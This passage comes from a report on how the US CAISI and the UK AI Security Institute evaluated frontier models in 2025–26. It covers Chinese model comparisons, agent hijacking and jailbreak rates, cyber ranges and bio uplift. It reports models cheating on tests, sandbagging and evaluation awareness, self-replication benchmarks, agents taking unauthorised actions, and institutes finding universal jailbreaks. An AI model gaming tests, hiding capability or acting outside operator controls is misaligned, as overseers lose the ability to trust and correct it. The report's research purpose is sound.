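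The table lists the main tasks and the centre's progress on each by 24 November 2026. The second column is based on published work, so the centre may have done more in private.

| Task | Status | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate Chinese models for state talking points and censorship | Done for some models | DeepSeek, September 2025; Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 |
| Compare US and adversary systems, and track foreign adoption and competition | Done several times | Evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models |
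| Look for vulnerabilities and malign influence in adversaries' systems | Partly done | Tests of hijacking and harmful requests; no announced finding of a backdoor |
| Evaluate national security risks of frontier models with their developers | Under way | Very few results for American models |
| Build national security evaluations with agencies and researchers | Partly done | Private benchmarks; DualChem |
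| Work with US developers to protect their AI from security threats | Begun | A NIST notice of 2025 on collaboration with developers |
| Help federal agencies evaluate the AI they use | Partly done | An agreement on testing at the procurement stage; papers on methods |
| Bring AI into incident response | Partly done | Ten practices, October 2026 |
| Support NIST's consortium on measurement | Done by NIST | Relaunch in May 2026 |
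| Help the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with research on interpretability and control | Not shown | None on the centre's news list |

The last task is the closest the White House came to giving CAISI a role in preventing loss of control, but CAISI was only a junior partner in it and has published no results from it.

CAISI described its priorities in more commercial terms than the table suggests. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: the adoption of AI in the American economy, international conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. Testing can serve all five, but none commits the centre to finding out whether an American model is dangerous.

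### How CAISI compared DeepSeek with American models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its first large evaluation under its new name. It tested models from DeepSeek, whose R1 had attracted worldwide attention that January. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the 69-page report. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks), some of them public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

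CAISI measured capability as the share of tasks each model solved. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cyber. CAISI republished many of the scores in December, and the table shows, in percentages, the scores for six of the eight benchmarks it listed then.

| Benchmark and subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
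|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench, exploiting software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, school competition maths | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

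Lutnick welcomed the report as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His claim is right about hacking but overstates the gap in other areas. DeepSeek's V3.1 came within about a point of the best American score in general knowledge and beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics. It also beat gpt-oss on every benchmark in the December list except the two on hacking. Gpt-oss is in one respect the fairest comparison, because OpenAI, like DeepSeek, lets anyone download the model's weights.

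The second measure was resistance to agent hijacking, which NIST defines as hiding malicious instructions in data that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent does something harmful. CAISI ran the attacks in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the older R1 tried to send out two-factor security codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for American models.

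CAISI also tested the models with openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of these requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. This is the largest gap in the report and the most useful one for a company choosing a model for its customers.

The fourth measure was how often models repeated Chinese state narratives. CAISI wrote its own test because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. The technology site iHLS reports that the test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American ones, though the rates were low. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated them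 in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models.

CAISI also reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

### Objections to the DeepSeek evaluation

MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that CAISI described the results as preliminary and said that including a model was not an endorsement. Lutnick was less cautious, concluding that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

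The most detailed criticism of the report came from Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford develops open models with few built-in refusals, so he has a stake in how governments judge open models that are easy to jailbreak. He called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science", which goes too far, but several of his technical points deserve an answer.

Hartford objected that CAISI had left out open models such as Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models. He argued that if open models generally have weaker safeguards than closed ones, CAISI had presented a difference between open and closed models as one between China and the United States. CAISI did include one American open model, gpt-oss, which Hartford calls very easy to jailbreak. But one model is too few to settle the question, and NIST's announcement gives only a combined jailbreaking figure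 for the American models.

A related problem is that CAISI ran the models in different ways. It tested DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights on its own computers, but it must have used GPT-5 and Opus 4 through a hosted service, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release those weights. A hosted service can add filters around a model, while downloaded weights have only the safeguards the developer trained into them. The comparison is therefore useful to a business that wants to run DeepSeek's weights itself, but it is a poor guide to DeepSeek's own app, which CAISI did not test and which might do better or worse.

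Hartford accused NIST of blurring the distinction between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the weights on one's own machine, which does not. He also pointed out that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware. He is right that the security findings instead show that outsiders can easily misuse or manipulate the models. But this can still be a security problem, because a company whose agent follows instructions in a stranger's email may lose its passwords regardless of DeepSeek's intentions.

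He was also right that CAISI did not test whether American models favour American official positions. It asked all the models the same questions, but these covered only Chinese narratives, which was all the White House had requested. The test can therefore show that DeepSeek's models repeat Beijing's claims more often than American models do, but not which country's models are more biased overall.

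His objection to private benchmarks is weaker. Outsiders cannot check them, as he says, but a developer can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it more capable. CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek offered a good example.

### How later results changed

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In December 2025 CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 per cent of the state talking points, compared with 7 per cent for its answers in English. These figures cannot be compared with DeepSeek's because CAISI had expanded its list of questions. Few people had adopted the model, which had a tenth as many downloads after a month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month.

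In its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a new way to express a gap in capability, as a number of months. It applied item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit the results on 16 benchmarks, then converted capability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success.

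V4 scored about 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds of solving a given task. V4's score was close to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, and CAISI concluded that China lagged by about eight months. The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 varied by test. V4 scored 97 per cent on one mathematics test, against 100 for GPT-5.5, but an estimated 32 per cent against 71 on a set of hacking challenges.

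DeepSeek reported that V4 was level with American models only two months old. CAISI's lower estimate came partly from tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, including a private one on rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI also said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. This answers part of Hartford's complaint, although readers still have to trust CAISI about what the private test contains.

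The V4 evaluation reversed the earlier finding on cost. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Lutnick had presented the 2025 report as evidence that American AI dominates, and a centre that existed only to support him would be unlikely to have published the new result. In June, a letter about CAISI from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited the V4 evaluation.

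CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, was the most thorough of the 2026 evaluations. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, by the Beijing company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in cyber it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. The gap with US models seems to have narrowed since V4, but CAISI had also changed the tests. It did not list a GLM-5.2 result for an abstract reasoning benchmark on which V4 had done badly.

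The security results differed sharply from those of 2025. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks against GLM-5.2, and none worked. When an automated system tailored attacks to the model, it resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak.

But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw) step by step, without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The biology test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so the results are evidence of weak safeguards but little evidence of uplift. CAISI also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model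 can remove its refusals entirely, so the results are a lower limit on how easily people could misuse it.

CAISI had also become more explicit about how the models it tested were hosted. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights with no added filters, and tested the American models' safeguards as offered to the public. It cautioned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results.

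Also in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested the cyber skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) noted that Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, eleven days after releasing the model. UK AISI said in summary that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. NIST later listed another evaluation, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

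| Model | Published | Capability | Security and safeguards | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Far behind in cyber, closer elsewhere | Much weaker than American models | Four times the American level |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Slightly above V3.1 | Not reported | 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not reported | Not reported |
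| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Level with a model six months old | Mixed | Not reported |

The last column is surprising because state narratives were the one subject the White House had specifically asked CAISI to look for in Chinese models. By mid-2026, CAISI's main evaluations no longer covered state narratives, though they all still tested hacking. CAISI has not explained the omission. Its staff may have thought that a model's hacking skills mattered more.

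### Work with American developers

The House Science Committee (2026) said in a hearing paper that CAISI tests "the most advanced American and foreign AI models". The public evidence that it tests American models is mostly indirect. The American and British institutes published results from two joint pre-deployment tests before Trump returned to office, but NIST's list of the centre's news, as of 24 November 2026, contains no later report of that kind on an American model.

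There is good indirect evidence that the testing continued. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the capabilities of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The public versions have those safeguards on, so OpenAI and Anthropic must have given CAISI special access, which it used for more than advising the two companies privately.

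On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in attacking the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview completed 57 per cent of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 completed 41 per cent and GLM-5.2 completed 21 per cent. CAISI thus published evidence that an American model was far better at building exploits than the Chinese model it was assessing, but it put that evidence in an appendix and drew no conclusion about the risk.

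CAISI has been more open about methods. In December 2025 it described how models cheat on tests of agents, either by finding the solution somewhere they should not look or by exploiting a flaw in the automated marking. NIST reported that in 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found the answer online three times and OpenAI's o3 once, while the other models, including DeepSeek's, never did. According to NIST, such cases made up at least 0.3 per cent of the test records for that benchmark, too few to change the rankings much. They are more important as a warning to other testers. CAISI published them even though the models involved were American.

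CAISI still depended on voluntary agreements with American developers. In 2025, NIST presented this collaboration as a task from the Action Plan. The agreements it listed for 2026 were with other kinds of partner. One is with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies. That agreement supports the evaluation of models before the government adopts them on its USAi platform. This gives companies a commercial reason to cooperate, since a model that did badly might lose government customers. Another is a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

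CAISI has reasonable grounds to keep many results private. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous, and companies might share less if they expected CAISI to publish every flaw. But ranking Chinese models against American ones gives the public little information about whether the American ones are safe, and most Americans are more likely to use an American model.

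### DualChem

The centre's main public work on chemical risk is DualChem, a benchmark published in October 2026, shortly after the centre's second renaming, as CAISSI. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with the centre under a research agreement of February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts selected its 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and that reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are dual-use, meaning that the same method might produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, which models can more easily recognise.

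Scale tested about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. Scale's researchers also compared the models' judgements of risk with those of experts and found large differences. Models still answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

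This last finding is the most interesting because a model that rates a question as high-risk and low-benefit, then answers it anyway, is not acting on its own assessment. That is a more obvious fault than simply answering a dual-use question, which is not necessarily wrong because most people who ask about synthesis are students or chemists.

The published accuracy figures are harder to interpret because they include no comparison with a novice who has no model, although Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. Fifty per cent accuracy could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how well a person with a search engine would do.

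Nearly everything public about DualChem also comes from Scale, the product's vendor. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in any area the government wanted, a claim that also promotes Scale's services. Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking how hard or realistic the questions are. Fenkell said the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national security subject to start with, so the security mandate shaped the benchmark even though a private company built it.

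### Agents that act without instructions

Also in October, the centre issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of frontier models. It wrote them with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the practices cover AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's rules and controls, including those meant to preserve human oversight.

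This is close to the definition of loss of control that both governments used in 2023, but the officials arrived at it through cybersecurity. They organised the practices into the phases that security teams use for a cyber attack: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Under these practices, a developer should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that it has contained an agent before letting it resume work, and notify the government. The centre drew on NIST's guide to cyber incidents and its own experience of testing frontier models.

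Treating a disobedient agent like an intruder has clear advantages. Companies already have people who know how to isolate a system and preserve the evidence, and the developer can cut off the agent's access without first settling whether it "wanted" to escape. But incident response starts only after something has gone wrong. Alignment research has to address why a model ignores its instructions and how to train one that follows them. A security team also normally assumes that it can still shut the system down, which would not be possible in the worst cases of loss of control.

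NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents in May, before the July incident at OpenAI that the British human rights committee cited. It presented the practices as progress on the Action Plan's incident response task. Treating the subject as part of cybersecurity let the centre address it without a change to its mandate, even though Lutnick had left it off his list of risks. The practices, including notifying the government, are voluntary, so a developer embarrassed by an incident could still keep it quiet.

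### A count of the centre's public outputs

The count below covers June 2025 to 24 November 2026. It combines NIST's news list for the centre, posts on CAISI's research blog up to June 2026, and two outputs on neither list, the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation and DualChem. Each output counts once, under its main subject, and two notices about measurement science count as one because they appear to describe the same work. The count excludes calls for public comment and anything first published under the centre's old name. It also excludes the evaluation programme that Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, because a different NIST division runs it.

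| Main subject | Outputs | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models | 6 | DeepSeek (twice), Kimi (twice), GLM (twice) |
| Methods of measurement and testing | 6 | Statistics, monitoring after release, international practices, measurement science, two posts on cheating and test records |
| Security and standards for agents | 3 | Tool use, a standards initiative, hijacking competitions |
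| Agreements and collaboration | 3 | US developers, the General Services Administration, OpenMined |
| Incident response | 1 | The ten practices of October 2026 |
| Chemical risk | 1 | DualChem, published by Scale |
| **Total** | **20** | |

Counting outputs gives a short blog post the same weight as a 69-page report, and it misses classified or confidential work. A halt in publication in 2026 may also have kept other results off the lists. Classifying the outputs by the risks tested would give a different result, since at least five of the six evaluations of Chinese models covered hacking and one covered biology. No output had bias or discrimination as its main subject. The closest work was CAISI's measurement of Chinese state narratives in two of the evaluations.

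## What the UK institute tested after February 2025

UK AISI has published more about American models than CAISI has. Since its renaming it has reported how well leading models can hack, advise on laboratory work and copy themselves, and how long its experts take to break through the models' safeguards. The cyber results are the most detailed. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and by May 2026 two American models had outpaced even that. That November, the institute's directors warned the prime minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

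### How the institute divided the work

The AI Security Institute's May 2025 research agenda separated research on risks from research on solutions. The risk teams cover the six domains the institute chose after the renaming, from cyber misuse to human influence. Two more teams work on measurement. One checks the statistics behind the institute's findings, and the other tries to get the best performance out of each model. A model that fails a test for lack of good tools or instructions looks safer than it is.

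Three teams work on solutions. The safeguards team tests the measures that stop people from misusing a model. The control team studies how to prevent harm from a model that may be trying to cause it, for instance by having other models monitor its work. The alignment team studies how to make models that don't try to cause harm. Only the safeguards team deals mainly with human attackers, which is surprising for a security institute.

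The control team focuses on models that developers use inside their own companies, where a model may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. It drafts safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. One example is the argument that an AI agent won't leak confidential data, which depends on three claims: the testers brought out the agent's full ability to leak data, the controls work at least as well in use as in testing, and the developer was cautious in predicting later behaviour from the tests. A good test result can't prove the last two claims because they concern what happens after testing.

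The institute kept the details of its chemical and biological work out of the agenda but published some of them in December 2025 in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. It did not name the models it tested. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report will appear regularly and does not aim to recommend policy. The table shows four of the report's main trends, each for the best models at the time.

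| Skill tested | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the score of PhD-level experts, 2022 | 60% above it |

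### Time horizons in hacking

A success rate shows how a model did on one set of tasks, but it is hard to compare across years as the tasks change. UK AISI therefore also estimates time horizons, using a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the procedure for hacking:

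1. The testers give every task a length. They timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks, and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. Each model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
3. From its success rates on short and long tasks, the testers estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. This is its time horizon at 80 per cent reliability.
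4. They take the most capable models at each date and fit an exponential curve to their horizons. The steepness of the curve gives the doubling time.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The testers would expect it to succeed at four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in the institute's collection. The 16 minutes refers to the expert's time, and the model may finish much sooner or later.

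Eighty per cent reliability is a demanding threshold. By mid-2025, the best models could already complete hacking tasks of over an hour at 50 per cent reliability, which is enough to show that an attack is possible. Eighty per cent is closer to what someone would want before leaving a model to work alone, although a criminal who can easily try again may accept much less.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering. The November estimate was eight months at both the 50 and 80 per cent thresholds, so the choice of threshold does not explain the fall.

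The choice of starting date may explain some of the difference. The eight-month trend in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023, so it seems to include a slower period that the February estimate leaves out. The starting date also made a large difference in a separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Progress sped up on both sets of figures, but probably less abruptly than a fall from 8 months to 4.7 within one winter suggests.

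The gap between the horizons predicted by the two estimates grows quickly. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. For *d* = 8 the factor is about 2.8, and Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would become 45. For *d* = 4.7 the factor is about 5.9, and 16 minutes would become 94. After a second year the horizons would be about two hours and nine hours. The table applies the same calculation to the two outside estimates. METR's estimate covers software tasks in general, and Lyptus used a 50 per cent threshold, so only the growth rates are comparable.

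| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 16-minute horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 69 minutes |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes |
| METR, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 116 minutes |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed, then exceeded both of the institute's trends. The institute had six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being twelve hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and it also completed the sixth every time once the testers removed the token limit.

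These scores are so high that the horizon is hard to measure. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and finding it requires tasks long enough for the model to fail fairly often. The testers had almost none. UK AISI could therefore say that the two models were above the trend, but not how far above. It also said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

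The 4.7-month estimate is reasonably stable. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The token limit makes models look weaker than they are, but the institute keeps it because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The small number of long tasks could bias the result in either direction. UK AISI also found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and undetected cheating would make them look stronger.

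### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Most of the tasks behind the time horizons test one skill at a time. A real attacker has to combine many skills, so UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. In December 2025 it reported that models still struggled with these. On one nine-stage range, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two.

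The institute's best-known range is called The Last Ones and represents a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker aims to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones to measure partial progress. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. It gave the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit it uses for time horizons.

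UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control technology. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first, so the failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial control technology.

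In May the institute reported on a newer version of the same model.

| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

The difference between three and six could be due to chance, since there were only ten attempts each. The three completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before. The improvement also came without a new model release, so a government that tests each model only once, before launch, could miss it.

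All these results come from ranges with no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but the institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It planned new ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

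The token budget creates an error in the other direction, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and an attacker with more money might get further. The results are therefore a fairly good guide to the danger for a small organisation with out-of-date software, but a poor one for a bank with a security team, where the defences missing from the tests probably matter much more than the token budget.

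In April, without waiting for tests against defended networks, ministers sent business leaders an open letter about the cyber risks of new AI systems. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) connected the warning with the institute's results for Mythos. Sceptics thought people should calm down, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* summarises one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the models' abilities, because a released model has safeguards and attackers need time to learn how to use it.

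Safeguards will also protect people only for a limited time if similar models become free to download. In July 2026 UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag was shorter on single skills than on the ranges. CAISI had reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, so the two institutes agree on the rough size of the gap. If the gap stays this size, criminals in other countries will be able to run a model similar to Mythos Preview on their own computers within a year of its announcement.

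### Chemistry and biology

Kyle told the Munich conference in February 2025 that models had reached PhD level on sets of science questions. UK AISI has since published more of the evidence, including a comparison with ordinary internet users, which scores on question sets don't provide.

The question sets are private and contain more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology. Specialists scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. The best models now score about 60 per cent higher than the specialists in biology, which gives them a score of roughly 61 per cent. On questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, biology experts scored 44 per cent. The best models scored almost 90 per cent higher, which gives them a score of a little over 80 per cent. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts at advising on such problems from photographs.

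Longer tasks required a model to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. An AI judge marked each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five meant at least one essential part was missing. The researchers then tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the judge's marks. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

The most informative result comes from an uplift study in which the institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing virus. One group could use frontier models and the other only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

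A ratio of odds is easy to misread as a ratio of success rates. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a success rate of one in ten in the internet group to about one in three with a model, and a rate of one in two to about four in five. The institute didn't give the two groups' success rates, so readers can tell that the models helped a good deal but not how many novices got usable instructions.

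Writing instructions is also easier than following them. The institute reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers. The second finding may not mean that consulting the model helped, because the most determined participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully. In 2025, models could find the DNA sequences for a standard design task but still struggled to put a complete design together.

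Together, the studies are much better evidence of uplift than scores on question sets such as DualChem, but they fall well short of showing that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon.

In October 2026 UK AISI published two further studies, both on how to restrict AI tools built specifically for biology. In the first, it tested whether developers can make an open protein model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. This worked and left the model's other abilities largely intact, but further training by a user might undo it. In the second, it tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. If they can, any policy of giving the tool only to approved scientists would be less effective.

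### Safeguards

The safeguards team tries to make models answer forbidden questions, as an attacker would. It mainly looks for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many kinds of malicious request to the same model. By December 2025 UK AISI had found one for every system it had tested.

The institute measures a safeguard's strength by how long its experts need to defeat it. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts defeated the first system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

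DSIT's press release called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The comparison involves only two systems, in one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. Simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on other recent systems, and the same model was often much easier to break on subjects outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. Using data from a public competition, the institute found that capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The amount of work the developer had put into the defences mattered most.

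Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has automated an attack, the hours an expert would need do little to hinder others who have the program.

### Criminal misuse

The criminal misuse team, the main addition Kyle announced in Munich, has published much less than the cyber team. Its first method, described in the AI Security Institute's agenda, tests whether models will help with crime. The team worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical assistance. Some were openly criminal, such as a request for help with embezzlement, and others could have had an innocent purpose. The team reworded the requests to make a larger set and gave them to several models. Another model then sorted the answers into refusals, insubstantial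 help and substantial help.

The agenda acknowledges that these tests had limits. They used only text, and each consisted of a single request, whereas a real fraudster can ask follow-up questions. They also measured willingness to help, so a confident but useless answer might count against a model as much as a useful one. The team planned studies comparing people using a model with people using internet search, as the biologists had done.

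UK AISI published three blog posts mainly about this work between the renaming and late November 2026. The first, in mid-2025, introduced the team's plans for tracking how AI might enable future crimes. The second, in December 2025, described the institute's approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The third, in early 2026, presented a way to measure how far text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, rather than only with single requests.

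The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's main public account of its findings, appeared ten months after the renaming. It has no chapter on criminal misuse, the subject Kyle had added, even though crime was one of the reasons for the new name. The new team had had little time to produce results, and some of its findings may be too useful to criminals to publish. The report's chapter on societal impacts, a heading kept from 2023, covers persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots.

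### Loss of control

UK AISI tests models for abilities they would need to escape human control. One is self-replication, which it measured with 11 of the 20 evaluations in its benchmark, RepliBench. Two models scored above 60 per cent in the summer of 2025. They were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy of themselves and keeping it running. The institute thought real self-replication was unlikely to succeed at that point, because a model would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing.

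A second line of work concerns sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, hiding what it can do. Sandbagging could make any of the institute's other results misleading, since a model that hid its skill at hacking would appear safe. Models can sandbag when told to. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models had done so unprompted and found none, although a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

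That search relied on what models wrote while reasoning, so it would have missed a model that didn't write down its intention. The institute's methods for detecting sandbagging were also less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task than on small models. The lack of evidence was therefore mildly reassuring in 2025, and will become less so if models improve faster than the detection methods.

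In 2026, UK AISI recorded AI agents taking unauthorised actions in its tests. Its concern about control was now based on this behaviour as well as on what models could do when told to.

### The directors' letter

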